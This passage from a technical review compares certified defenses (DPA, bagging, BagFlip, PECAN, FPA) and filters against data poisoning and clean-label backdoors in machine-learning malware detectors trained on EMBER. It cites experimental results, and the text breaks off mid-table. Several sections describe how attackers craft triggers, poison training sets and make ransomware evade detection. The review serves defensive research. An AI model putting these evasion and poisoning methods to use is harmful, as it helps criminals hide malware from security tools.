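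Assigning samples to training sets by their position in a hash group does not affect the proof against label flips, because the hash ignores the label. The proof fails for inserted samples, as it does when a vendor assigns files by row number. Each group has about 550 samples, and inserting one near the start moves every later sample in the group to the next training set, so all 21 forests change. Keeping the samples in order of arrival would not prevent this, because honest files keep arriving after the attacker's. The certified radius for insertions is therefore zero, however large the majority. A vendor can restore the proof by training each forest directly on one hash group and accepting training sets of slightly unequal size.

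Feature selection on pooled data can undermine even the guarantee against label flips. Anisetti and colleagues reduced 25,802 features to the 1,000 most informative about the labels, but they did so before flipping any labels. In a real attack, the false labels would already be in the data and could influence which features are selected.

### Trees that resist evasion

Papers on "robust decision trees" usually study evasion. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, call a model f robust at x if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every change δ up to a chosen size. This definition varies the test input and keeps the training set fixed, which is the reverse of what a proof against trigger-less poisoning does. One of their six datasets concerns malware, but none of their experiments involves poisoning.

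Defenses for decision trees and forests include choosing splits that are hard to evade, making robustness one of the goals of boosting, and training on noisy copies of the data. Some of these methods come with proofs. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) derives guarantees for boosted trees, but only against changes to the test input. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) reports that adding altered copies of training samples raised XGBoost's robustness score against one evasion attack from 0.37 to 0.76 on phishing data, but this result comes without a proof of robustness.

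All of these methods treat the training labels as correct and try to give inputs close to a training sample that sample's label. This could make poisoning worse. If an attacker gets one piece of ransomware into the training set labeled "benign", robust training may extend that label to its close variants.

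## What happens to the guarantee when the attacker also alters the test file?

The certificates for DPA and bagging cover only changes to the training data, but a backdoor attacker also adds a trigger to the ransomware. The certificates still hold for the altered file, though they prove less about it than a vendor might expect.

### What DPA proves about a file with a trigger

Let D be the clean training set, D′ the poisoned one, x the original ransomware and x′ the version with the trigger. The vendor has only D′ and x′. Levine and Feizi prove their theorem for any fixed input, so the vendor can apply it to x′ as to any other file. If the certified radius covers the poisoned samples, then

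A(D′, x′) = A(D, x′).

In other words, an ensemble trained on clean data would have given the altered file the same verdict. The original file x does not appear in the equation, so DPA doesn't prove that a clean ensemble would have detected the ransomware once it carried the trigger.

Suppose a detector has 3,000 parts and the criminal adds 100 poisoned files. The votes might look like this:

| Training data | File | Votes for malware | Votes for benign |
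|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original ransomware | 2,400 | 600 |
| Clean | Ransomware with trigger | 1,300 | 1,700 |
| Poisoned | Ransomware with trigger | 1,200 | 1,800 |

The vendor knows only the last row. The benign verdict has a certified radius of 300, which covers the 100 poisoned files, and the certificate is correct because the clean ensemble also classifies the altered file as benign. The trigger moved 1,100 votes without any poisoning, so the attack succeeded as evasion.

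If the trigger alone had moved only 200 votes, the clean ensemble would have voted 2,200 to 800 for malware, and 100 poisoned files could not have reversed that result. DPA therefore stops backdoors that depend on a small amount of poison.

A trigger is more likely to work without poisoning when the base models are weak. A model trained on 200 files has few examples of each pattern, so a few altered values may outweigh the rest of its evidence. The trigger may also be well suited to evasion, since one strategy of Severi and colleagues picks values that a model already associates strongly with harmless software. Triggers from their other strategies often made an unpoisoned neural network misclassify almost all the harmless programs that carried them. An attacker wants the opposite error, malware classified as harmless, but this result shows how much a trigger can change an unpoisoned model's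 predictions.

When Zhang and colleagues attacked DPA on EMBER, it classified some malware with triggers as benign, with a certified radius large enough to cover all the poison. The poison therefore cannot have caused those errors. An ensemble trained on clean data would have made them too, either because of the trigger or because it would have missed the malware even without the trigger.

### An evasion proof for each base model

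PECAN covers altered test files by adding a second proof to DPA. The vendor trains the base models as in DPA. For each new file, the vendor tries to prove that each base model would give the same verdict however an attacker changed up to s features of the file. A base model without such a proof abstains.

Let N₁ be the number of models with a proven vote for the winning verdict, N₂ the number with a proven vote for the other verdict, and N₃ the number that abstain. With t again allowing for ties, the certified radius is

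r = ⌊(N₁ − N₂ − N₃ − t) / 2⌋.

If the number inside the brackets is negative before halving, PECAN issues no certificate. A radius of 0 means the verdict is safe against the trigger, but only if the training data is clean.

The proof divides the base models into three groups. Some abstain, and the proof assumes that the trigger makes all of them vote for the rival label. At most r others have a poisoned sample in their training data, and the proof assumes that they vote for the rival label too. The remaining models have clean training data and are proven robust to the trigger, so their votes can't change. The winning label therefore keeps at least N₁ − r votes, and the rival label gets at most N₂ + N₃ + r. The formula gives the largest r for which the winning label still wins.

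For example, suppose that 94 of 100 base models classify a piece of ransomware as malware. A larger trigger budget makes proofs harder to find, so more of the models abstain:

| Features the trigger may change | Proven malware votes | Proven benign votes | Abstentions | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 43 |
| 1 | 82 | 6 | 12 | 31 |
| 3 | 60 | 4 | 36 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 3 | 47 | no certificate |

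In the second row, 31 poisoned samples can at worst reduce the malware votes from 82 to 51, with the other 49 going to benign. One more poisoned sample could produce a tie, which counts as benign. In the last row, 94 models still classify the original file as malware, but only 50 have a proof, so PECAN can't certify the verdict even with clean training data.

With two verdicts, the radius depends only on N₁, the number of winning votes that come with a proof. For a malware verdict from 100 models, the radius is N₁ − 51, so each winning vote without a proof lowers it by one poisoned sample. The 3,000-part detector needs 2,701 malware votes to withstand modification of 0.1% of the training set, and under PECAN all of those votes must also come with a proof against the trigger.

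PECAN's radius is of little use without the trigger budget it assumes. Rose and Oprea instead describe the whole region of attacks that a verdict can withstand. Their framework sets separate limits on the number of poisoned samples and on changes to each sample's features, its label, and the test file. Like the backdoor version of BagFlip, it adds random noise to the test file, whereas PECAN's proofs are deterministic.

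Zhang and colleagues also prove that PECAN's certificate works for a vendor who has only the poisoned data and the altered file. If the attack stayed within both budgets, then

A(D′, x′) = A(D, x).

The altered ransomware gets the same verdict that a clean ensemble would have given the original. That verdict can still be wrong, because the clean ensemble might have missed the original.

An attacker who can't change a certified verdict may still be able to prevent certification by finding a trigger that leaves many base models without a proof, so that the detector abstains. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a fallback system or human review when this happens.

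### How interval bounds certify a network

Zhang and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, a method based on interval bounds, to obtain the evasion proofs for the neural networks in their malware experiments. Suppose that all features lie between 0 and 1, and that a neuron adds three of them with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5. For a file with the values 1, 0 and 1, the result is 2.5. An attacker who may change any one feature can lower this by at most 2, by setting the first feature to 0, and can't raise it, so the result must lie between 0.5 and 2.5. The same calculation gives a range for every neuron in the first layer, then in the next layer, and finally for the network's score. If the whole range of scores falls on one side of the threshold, no change to a single feature can alter the verdict.

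Like the parameter limits of Sosnin and colleagues, these ranges are wider than necessary because the calculation takes the worst change for each neuron separately. CROWN-IBP partly corrects this by using linear formulas for the final bound. It also trains the network to keep its ranges narrow, which makes more verdicts provable but may lower accuracy.

The method needs a limit on each feature's value. File size has no natural maximum, so without one the range for any neuron that uses it could be infinite. The vendor can cap the feature but, as with feature scaling, must not base the cap on the pooled training data.

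PECAN can use any deterministic evasion proof, so the base models don't have to be neural networks. The evasion guarantees for boosted trees could also work, as long as their limit on changes to the file suits the expected trigger. The choice of proof method matters a great deal because simple interval methods leave many base models without a proof, while more exact methods are slow. Zhang and colleagues report that one of the more exact methods took 42 minutes to certify a single image for 100 large image networks.

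### Splitting the features instead of the files

*Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2024) proposes feature partition aggregation (FPA). The ℓ0 measure counts how many features an attacker changes, regardless of how much each one changes. In a table with one row per file and one column per feature, DPA divides the rows among the base models, while FPA divides the columns. Each FPA base model learns from all the files but uses only its own features.

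A changed feature can then affect only one vote, even if the attacker alters that feature in every training file and in the test file, because all of these changes are in the same column. The certified radius has the same formula as DPA's but counts altered features instead of poisoned samples.

With 23 base models, for example, each would get about 102 of EMBER's 2,351 features. A vote of 21 to 2 for malware has a radius of 9. A backdoor that uses the same nine features in every altered training file and in the ransomware cannot change this verdict, even if the attacker altered all 600,000 training files.

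FPA suits tabular data, where each column is a separate measurement and several columns may provide similar evidence. If one group of features is enough to recognise a piece of malware, another may be too. FPA also works with boosted trees, which usually do well on such data. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested it with 21 boosted-tree models on two tabular prediction tasks, neither involving malware. On a weather dataset with 128 features, the median radius was four features, and 76% of the predicted temperatures were within 3°C of the correct value. On a house-price dataset with 352 features, the median radius was three, and 66% of the predictions were within 15% of the correct price.

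Splitting the features prevents any base model from learning from a combination of features that belong to different groups. An encryption function and an unusual section might together indicate ransomware, but no model can learn this if each feature goes to a different one. The problem gets worse as the trigger grows, because the vendor then needs more groups with fewer features in each. When Zhang and colleagues tested FPA on photographs with a 64-pixel trigger, they divided each image among 256 models, so each model had four pixels and could only guess.

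FPA also withstands a fixed trigger more easily than a varied one. If an attacker uses three triggers that each change three features, with no overlap, each piece of ransomware has only three altered features, but FPA must allow for all nine altered columns in the training data. PECAN's trigger budget applies only to the file under test, so a budget of three features is enough.

FPA's guarantee does not cover inserted samples. A new file adds a value to every column, so all the base models learn from it, and the proof can't rule out that all of them change their votes. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to a criminal who uploads new programs to a public feed. It does apply to the many laboratory experiments in which researchers write the trigger into programs that are already in the training set. The base models also share the same labels, which the main guarantee assumes are correct.

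A vendor could combine the two methods by training a small FPA ensemble on each of DPA's parts. FPA's certificate would provide the evasion proof that PECAN needs, and PECAN would cover the inserted files. This would also work with boosted trees. But each model would be trained on only some of the features of perhaps 200 files, and neither paper reports a test of the combination.

### One edit can change hundreds of features

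PECAN and FPA both measure a trigger by the number of altered features. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021), a survey, distinguishes feature-space attacks, which change the numbers in a feature vector, from problem-space attacks, which change the program. The attacker has to change the program, and the detector then computes a new feature vector.

The feature definitions of Anderson and Roth show how much a simple edit can do to an EMBER vector:

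| Edit | Features that can change |
|---|---|
| Set a new timestamp | The timestamp, the shares of up to eight byte values, and some byte-entropy features |
| Append ordinary text | File size, most of the 256 byte shares, many of the 256 byte-entropy features, and the text statistics |
| Add a writable section | The number of sections, the number of writable sections, hashed section features, file size, and most byte features |
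| Import another function | The number of imports, one of 1,024 function slots, perhaps one of 256 library slots, and some byte features |

The byte features are the main reason an edit to the file can change more features than the guarantee allows. EMBER records what share of a file's bytes has each of the 256 possible values. Appending many copies of one value raises its share and lowers the share of every other value in the file. A second set of 256 features describes which byte values occur in more and less random stretches of the file, and these also add up to one. Even a new four-byte timestamp can exceed a budget of three features. An attacker could offset some of these changes by adjusting unused bytes elsewhere, but has no reason to stay within the vendor's budget.

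*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls such unplanned changes side-effect features. The term covers features that change because the edited program must still satisfy real-world constraints, such as working correctly. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adds that nobody can simply convert a chosen feature vector back into a program.

Severi and colleagues faced these problems when they built a tool to write triggers into Windows programs. They excluded the hashed features, which make up most of EMBER, because it is hard to find an edit that produces a chosen value. From the 35 features left, they removed those that depended on others, such as the total number of sections, which rises whenever the tool adds a writable section. The tool could set the remaining 17. Zhang and colleagues' malware experiments allowed triggers of one to three features.

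Hashing may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. Anderson and Roth note that Windows accepts almost any section name, and EMBER hashes the name to assign the section's size to one of 50 slots. An attacker could try names until one falls into the desired slot, which would take about 50 attempts on average.

A feature budget can also be too broad because it includes vectors that no program could have, such as one with an extra writable section but the same total number of sections. A base model may then have to abstain because of a vector that no attacker could produce.

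Limiting the size of each change instead of the number of changes doesn't solve the problem, because real edits often combine small changes to many features with large changes to a few. A size limit works well for appending a few bytes to a large program, which changes hundreds of byte shares slightly, but poorly for a new timestamp, which can change one feature by a large amount.

FPA could avoid some of this by keeping features that change together in the same base model, since its proof depends on how many models are affected. EMBER has eight natural groups: general information, headers, imports, exports, sections, byte shares, byte entropy and text. Suppose the vendor trains one model on each group, and all eight classify a file as malware. Appending unreadable bytes can change general information, byte shares and byte entropy, so the vote is 5–3 at worst and the verdict holds. Appending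 readable text also changes the text group, so the vote could be 4–4, and a tie counts as benign. Even the guarantee against unreadable bytes requires a unanimous vote, including from the exports model, and many programs don't export any functions.

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, also group related EMBER features, with about 50 in each group. Their defense is against evasion only. It classifies many altered copies of a file's feature vector, with some groups set to zero and noise added to some of the remaining features, and takes a vote. It certifies a distance in feature space, 0.23 in their worked example. EMBER measures file size in bytes, so without rescaling, one extra byte moves the vector by 1. More fundamentally, the formula for the distance comes from a method that adds Gaussian noise to every feature, but Giri and colleagues add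 noise to only a tenth of the features they keep, so the original proof does not apply to their detector.

Byte-based certificates would describe real edits more directly. Giri and colleagues list earlier detectors that read a program's raw bytes and have certificates against appended data or changes to one continuous block. One of these is deterministic, so it could in principle supply the evasion proofs for PECAN. The trigger budget would then be a block of bytes instead of a number of features. Adding a section would still fall outside a one-block budget, because it changes the headers as well as the contents. The base models would also be hard to train, because the deterministic detector builds on MalConv, a neural network with about a million parameters in Anderson and Roth's version, and each copy would be trained on only a small part of the training files.

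## What have experiments on malware data shown?

Nearly all the certified results on poisoned malware data come from Zhang and colleagues. They tested plain bagging and BagFlip in one paper, and DPA, FPA and PECAN in another. Most of the experiments use the first EMBER release, which has 2,351 features per file. A few use Contagio, a much smaller malware dataset.

### Trigger-less attacks

For bagging and BagFlip, Zhang and colleagues trained 1,000 neural networks on bags of about 300 EMBER samples, after reducing every feature to two values. They certified the verdicts on all 200,000 test files with 99.9% overall confidence. The first table gives certified accuracy, in percent, against an attacker who changes one feature in each poisoned sample. The sample counts are approximate because the paper reports rounded poisoning rates, from 0.07% to 0.33%.

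| Method | No poison | 400 samples | 800 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 300 | 82.7 | 75.1 | 66.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging, bags of 280 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 70.2 | 14.7 | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 5% noise | 79.2 | 75.9 | 69.3 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 10% noise | 78.2 | 69.4 | 62.1 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 1.7 |

The second table covers an attacker who can rewrite the poisoned samples completely.

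| Method | No poison | 300 samples | 600 | 900 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging, bags of 300 | 82.7 | 76.3 | 72.9 | 61.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bagging, bags of 280 | 79.1 | 76.2 | 73.5 | 68.5 | 14.7 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 5% noise | 79.2 | 76.8 | 72.4 | 62.0 | 30.4 | 0 |
| BagFlip, 10% noise | 78.2 | 70.8 | 63.2 | 41.2 | 11.6 | 0 |

BagFlip's best result is the 57.4% at 1,200 samples (0.20%), where plain bagging with the same bag size certifies nothing. This result holds only if the attacker changes just one feature per sample, but even a new timestamp can change several EMBER features. Without this restriction, it falls to 30.4%. At 900 rewritten samples, bagging with slightly smaller bags does better than BagFlip.

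Bagging drops suddenly to zero because so many votes are required. With bags of 300, a file needs about 923 of the 1,000 votes to withstand 900 modified samples, and 62% of the test files received that many correct votes. To withstand 1,200, a file needs about 987, and almost none received that many. Part of this requirement is a statistical safety margin. With 10,000 models instead of 1,000, about 96.4% of the votes would be enough to withstand 1,200 modified samples, so some files would probably be certified.

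An undefended network trained on EMBER was right about 98% of the time in the later experiments, so bagging lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points before any attack. Half of EMBER's test files are benign, so a program that labelled every file benign would have a certified accuracy of 50%, which is higher than the 30.4% and 41.2% in the tables. Its certified accuracy would stay at 50% against any amount of poison because it learns nothing from the training data.

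The 3.6-point gap in clean accuracy between bags of 300 and 280 is also surprisingly large for a difference of 20 samples. The paper gives no error bars, so some of the smaller differences in the tables may be due to chance.

DPA's best result on EMBER comes from the later paper, in which Zhang and colleagues split the training set into 3,000 parts. On ordinary test files, 79.1% of DPA's verdicts were correct and certified against 600 modified training samples (0.1%). Bagging reached about 73% at the same poisoning rate. The comparison isn't exact, because the DPA models were trained on already poisoned data and the bagging experiments used simplified features.

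DPA abstained on only 5.2% of these files, so at least 2,700 of its 3,000 models agreed on each of the other files. But it certified a wrong verdict for 15.7% of all the files. The base models, each trained on 200 files, made the same mistakes, so a large majority was not good evidence that a verdict was correct.

On Contagio, Zhang and colleagues used random forests instead of neural networks. This dataset has 6,000 training files and 4,000 test files, with 135 features per file, and each bag held only 30 files. Under the bagging formula, a unanimous vote could withstand up to 137 modified files, or 2.3% of the training set. That percentage is ten times EMBER's limit, but the number of files is only about a tenth of EMBER's. The paper plots the Contagio results as curves without giving the numbers. BagFlip again did better than bagging when the attacker poisoned many samples but changed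 only one feature in each, while bagging did better when the attacker could rewrite samples.

### Certificates against backdoors

Certifying predictions on EMBER is much harder when the attacker can also alter the test file. BagFlip could randomize only 5% of the features on EMBER without losing too much accuracy, compared with 20% of the pixels on handwritten digits, and so little noise gives a weak guarantee. Zhang and colleagues increased the bag size to 3,000 for this test, which by itself limits the radius to 139 modified samples. They describe the certified radius on EMBER as almost zero, even against a trigger of one feature. BagFlip produced useful backdoor certificates on Contagio, though its certified accuracy was much lower than against trigger-less attacks.

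On EMBER, PECAN's certified accuracy was well above BagFlip's at every poisoning rate Zhang and colleagues tested, although they published these results only as curves. They chose 200 and 400 parts so that PECAN's clean accuracy would be close to BagFlip's, and again allowed a trigger of one feature.

Those curves cover only very small amounts of poisoning. A unanimous vote of 200 models can withstand at most 100 additions or removals, equivalent to 50 modified samples, or 0.008% of the training set. With 400 models, the limit is 100 modified samples, or 0.017%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that PECAN's certified radii are small on large datasets such as EMBER. They suggest combining PECAN with filters, since a certificate against small amounts of poison would force an attacker to use more, which is easier for a filter to detect.

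### A direct comparison under attack

The most informative experiment tested several defenses against the same attack. Zhang and colleagues used the backdoor method of Severi, Meyer and colleagues to insert a three-feature trigger into 600 benign EMBER training samples, or 0.1% of the training set. They then added the trigger to malware in the test set. DPA and PECAN split the training data into 3,000 parts and abstained whenever they could not certify a verdict against 600 modified samples. FPA split the features into eight groups and had to certify its verdicts against three altered features.

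In the table, "missed" means that the detector labelled malware carrying the trigger as benign. The paper calls this the attack success rate. All figures are percentages.

| Defense | Malware missed | Malware detected | Abstained on malware | Clean test files correct | Abstained on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2 | 32.8 | – | 98.4 | – |
| Isolation Forest (filter) | 28.7 | 71.3 | – | 94.2 | – |
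| Friendly Noise (noisy training) | 58.8 | 41.2 | – | 95.1 | – |
| CROWN-IBP alone | 6.6 | 28.9 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 32.3 |
| DPA | 33.9 | 41.9 | 24.2 | 79.1 | 5.2 |
| FPA | 0.7 | 34.3 | 65.0 | 76.4 | 23.4 |
| PECAN | 2.2 | 29.5 | 68.4 | 42.4 | 56.4 |
| PECAN without abstention | 25.5 | 74.5 | – | 89.2 | – |

PECAN reduced the share of missed malware from 67.2% to 2.2%, but it also detected slightly less malware than the undefended network (29.5% compared with 32.8%). The improvement came from abstaining on files that the undefended network would have labelled benign. Whether this protects users depends on what the operator does with the files on which PECAN abstains, which also included more than half of the clean files.

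FPA had the best result of the certified methods, missing 0.7% of the malware and classifying 76.4% of clean files correctly. The test suited FPA because every poisoned sample carried the same three-feature trigger and the attacker inserted no new files. With eight models, FPA can certify a malware verdict against three altered features only if all eight agree, which helps explain why it abstained so often on malware.

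Zhang and colleagues also tried a harder version of the attack, with three different triggers of three features each. FPA then needed 23 groups to allow for nine altered features. It detected 13.1% of the malware and abstained on 86.7%, while PECAN detected 36.7% and abstained on 61.8%.

If PECAN always gives a verdict, it loses its guarantee but detects 74.5% of the malware. Isolation Forest, the best of the filters, detected 71.3%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that PECAN still does better, but the evidence is weak because they ran PECAN only once, and Isolation Forest's result is an average of five runs with a standard error of 8.7 percentage points. Isolation Forest also classified 5 percentage points more of the clean files correctly.

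### Why DPA missed a third of the malware

DPA's guarantee probably held despite the 33.9%. Every verdict in that figure had a certified radius large enough to cover all 600 poisoned samples, so the poison can't have caused these errors if the implementation met the conditions of the proof. Either the trigger would have hidden the malware even from a DPA model trained on clean data, or DPA would have missed the malware without the trigger too.

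Under the paper's definition, attack success should exclude malware that the detector also misses without the trigger, but the reported figures seem to include it. PECAN's certificate guarantees that a trigger of up to three features cannot change the verdict, so its attack success should be zero by that definition. The reported 2.2% must therefore be malware that PECAN also misses without the trigger. DPA's figure presumably includes such files too.

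DPA gave a certified but wrong verdict on 15.7% of the clean test files, and about half of the test files are malware. If these errors were split evenly between malware and benign files, DPA would miss about 16% of malware without any trigger. If all the errors were on malware, it would miss about 31%. The trigger could therefore account for anything from a few points of the 33.9% to more than half of it.

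The results for smaller triggers also support this explanation:

| Features in the trigger | Missed, no defense | Missed by DPA | DPA's certified errors on clean files | Missed by PECAN | PECAN correct on clean files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.8% | 25.2% | 14.3% | 3.8% | 72.6% |
| 2 | 44.3% | 33.9% | 14.3% | 3.4% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 33.9% | 15.7% | 2.2% | 42.4% |

With a one-feature trigger, DPA missed more malware than the undefended network, mainly because the backdoor was weak and DPA's base models were less accurate. With two or three features, the backdoor worked much better against the undefended network, while DPA's misses levelled off at about a third of the malware.

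In *Data Sanitization Approach to Mitigate Clean-Label Attacks Against Malware Detection Systems*, Ho, Reddy and colleagues (2022) provide independent evidence that triggers can themselves help malware evade detection. They studied a clean-label backdoor attack on EMBER and found that malware with the trigger often escaped detection even by a model trained on clean data. In one case, the clean model detected only 3.57% of the malware with the trigger.

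This explanation of DPA's result is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not report how a DPA ensemble trained on clean data classifies the same malware with and without the trigger. That experiment would show how much of the 33.9% is due to evasion.

### Do filters work better?

The filters in the comparison did badly because they could not find most of the poison. Zhang and colleagues report what four of them removed from the 600,000 training samples:

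| Filter | Samples removed | Poisoned samples removed, out of 600 | Malware missed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation Forest | 73,961 | 146 | 28.7% |
| HDBSCAN | 122,323 | 204 | 63.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 5,000 | 134 | 67.1% |
| MDR | 647 | 0 | 63.6% |

Isolation Forest removes samples that are easy to separate from the rest, while HDBSCAN looks for suspicious clusters. HDBSCAN removed more of the poisoned samples, but the backdoor remained far more effective than after Isolation Forest. The number of poisoned samples removed therefore doesn't explain Isolation Forest's success. Isolation Forest may have removed the most influential ones, or the difference may partly be chance, since both averages have standard errors of about 9 to 12 points.

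Other researchers report much better results from filters. Ho and colleagues used nested training, which trains an ensemble on different subsets of the data to identify poisoned samples. Small random changes to the features affect a backdoored model's predictions more for poisoned samples than for ordinary ones, and the method uses this difference to tell them apart. On EMBER, it raised the detection rate for malware with the trigger from 3.42% to 93.2%. When the training data was clean and the trigger worked only as evasion, it raised the rate from 3.57% to 93.2%.

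Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, criticise nested training as expensive and harmful to accuracy. Their own filter assumes that all the poison is in files labelled benign. It works as follows:

1. Fit a decision tree to find the 16 features that best separate malware from benign files.
2. Use those features to group the benign files into clusters. Poisoned files should end up close together because they share the trigger's values.
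3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with all the malware.
4. Add the clusters on which this model makes the smallest errors, retrain, and repeat until 80% of the clusters are included.
5. Discard the remaining clusters, or replace their most important feature values with values from the accepted files.

A defense that discards suspicious clusters of training data was tested on boosted trees trained on a tenth of EMBER, against two of the strongest attack strategies from the backdoor study by Severi, Meyer and colleagues. It reduced attack success from 98.7% to 6.2% at a poisoning rate of 4%, and from 59.4% to 21.0% at a rate of 2%. A refined version, which uses how much the model's error on each cluster changes during training, kept attack success between 5.6% and 7.0% at all four rates tested. In each case, the detector trained on the filtered data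 flagged about 2% of benign files as malware.

Replacing the feature values instead of discarding the files worked badly. At a 2% poisoning rate, attack success rose from 59.4% to 68.2%.

These results look much better than PECAN's, but the experiments differ. Severi and colleagues used boosted trees, which are more accurate on EMBER than networks trained on 200 files. Their lowest poisoning rate was 0.5%, five times the rate in the PECAN comparison, and larger amounts of poison may be easier to detect with a filter that looks for clusters. They also counted an attack as successful only if a clean model would have detected the malware, so their figures exclude most of the evasion that probably inflated DPA's.

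The filters also come with no guarantee. Severi and colleagues note that an attacker who knew about their method could build the trigger partly from unimportant features. This would make the poisoned files less likely to form a cluster, but it would probably also weaken the backdoor. Severi and colleagues did not test such an attack.

More recent studies of filters give mixed results. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, used an ensemble of similar models to filter the training data for a boosted-tree detector, and caught up to 95.6% of poisoning attempts. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, had less success with Deep KNN, a filter that compares each sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours. They added 100 variants of the TikTok app, all labelled as malware, to the training data of several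 Android detectors. The variants were each other's nearest neighbours and had the same false label, so the filter corrected few of them. In a separate attack that mislabelled 10% of the benign apps at random, the filter raised a neural network's detection rate by 20 points but lowered that of boosted trees by about as much.

### DPA with only five parts

The newest test of DPA on malware splits the training data into far too few parts to give a useful certificate. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed a few bytes in each of 30 malware files until 13 antivirus engines all labelled it benign. They also inserted byte patterns from malware into 30 harmless programs so that engines would label them malicious. They then added up to 100 poisoned versions of each file to the training data of eight detectors, including one based on EMBER. The attack succeeded if a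 detector misclassified the original file.

At the highest poisoning rate, DPA reduced the attack's success rate from 92.1% to 86.4%. When the labels came from Microsoft Defender alone, DPA reduced it from 97.9% to 88.9%. Five filters performed similarly, with attack success rates between 82.1% and 93.1%.

This is consistent with DPA's guarantee. Yang and colleagues used five parts, so even a unanimous vote could withstand at most two poisoned samples. With 100 poisoned versions of each target, every part would receive about 20, and all five base models would learn the wrong label. To certify a verdict against 100 added files, DPA would need at least 200 parts. Their training set had roughly 160,000 files, so each part would have about 800. They did not test DPA with that many parts, or at their lowest poisoning rate, where each target had five poisoned versions.

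### What nobody has tested

No certified results for poisoned malware data appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026. In the closest recent work, Giri and colleagues address evasion rather than poisoning, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested their certificates for label flipping on images rather than malware. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from a US security research project, describes a 2025 method that removes backdoors from malware classifiers after training but offers no certificate.

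The largest gap is the lack of certified results for boosted trees on malware. Boosted trees are a standard choice for EMBER features and might learn more than a neural network from a partition of 200 files. DPA's proof covers them, so a researcher would only need to train the ensemble and count the votes. FPA has certified results with boosted trees on other tabular data. Anisetti and colleagues tested voting ensembles of random forests on Android malware, but they measured only accuracy under random poisoning, not certified radii.

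All the certified EMBER results also use old data, from files scanned in or before 2017. None use EMBER2024, which has more than five times as many files as EMBER's labelled training set. A larger dataset could be split into more parts of the same size, but newer malware may be harder to learn from small parts, and EMBER's accuracy figures can't show whether it is.

Researchers have not tried the improved versions of DPA on malware either. The run-off election would not help with two classes, but finite aggregation could enlarge the radius when a vote is close. Averaging several models on each part could make the votes more accurate, and collective certificates could show how many verdicts one attack can change across a test set. Averaging and collective certificates could use the 3,000-part split that Zhang and colleagues tested.

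## Are the guarantees large enough for the poisoning attackers can manage?

The useful certificates on EMBER cover poisoning rates of about 0.1% to 0.2%. Published attacks on malware detectors have poisoned between 0.015% and almost 9% of the training data. Whether the guarantees are large enough therefore depends on which attack a vendor fears and on how many files an attacker can get into a real training set. There is very little evidence about the latter.

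### Attack sizes beside certified sizes

Severi and colleagues introduced clean-label backdoors against malware detectors. In their basic experiment, they wrote a trigger of eight feature values into benign EMBER samples and retrained the boosted trees. With 6,000 poisoned samples (1% of the training set), the new model detected less than 3% of the malware that carried the trigger. With 1,500 (0.25%), it detected less than half. Both figures count only malware that the clean model had detected. The false-positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points, so routine tests would not have exposed the attack.

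That attacker could set any feature to any value found in benign files. Severi and colleagues then tested an attacker who could change only the 17 features that their tool could write into real programs, and who could query the model but not inspect it. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the model still detected about 45% of the malware with the trigger. Their weakest attacker also had to design the trigger on a different model, with a fifth of the training data. This attacker lowered detection by about 11 percentage points at a 1% poisoning rate and 40 points at 4%.

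In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) tried to hide one malware file at a time. Their trigger was a set of extra sections, which do not affect how a program runs. Boosted trees trained on EMBER missed the chosen file half of the time when 4.1% of the training data carried the trigger, and every time at 8.7%. For a neural network, the corresponding figures were 3.7% and 7.5%. They also tested a trigger-less attack on whole malware families. At 1% poisoning, it cut the boosted trees' average detection rate for the targeted family from 95% to 47%. However, it also lowered overall accuracy by three points, and its changes to the feature vectors might not be possible in a working program.

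More recent attacks need less poison because attackers select it more effectively. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tests poisoning 1% of the training data for boosted trees, using samples from EMBER and from the 64-bit Windows programs in EMBER2024. On EMBER2024, one trigger hid 15% of the malware when it was added to random benign files and 99% when it was added to benign files that resembled malware. The researchers changed only feature vectors and did not build the altered programs. *RAMP* (2026) presents another way to strengthen clean-label backdoors.

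False labels can be even more efficient. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček used automatic tools to alter malware until it looked benign, then added some of the altered files to the training data with the label "benign". When these files made up 0.5% of the data, a boosted-tree detector missed 92.8% of other altered malware, up from 26.1% without poisoning. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.996. The result may overstate the danger, because the dataset had only 17 malware families and the detector trained on it did badly on other malware. On a second, more varied dataset, the detector missed 72.9% of the altered malware even before poisoning, so poisoning could not raise that share as much.

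In the smallest attack, Lan and colleagues tried to make Android detectors flag the harmless TikTok app. Five mislabelled variants in a training set of about 32,900 apps were enough to fool three models when the detection threshold allowed a 1% false-positive rate.

The table lists these attacks alongside the certificates, in order of poisoning rate. Where a paper gives only a rate, the count is calculated from that rate and the size of the training set.

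| Attack or certificate | Training files | Poisoned samples | Share | Result |
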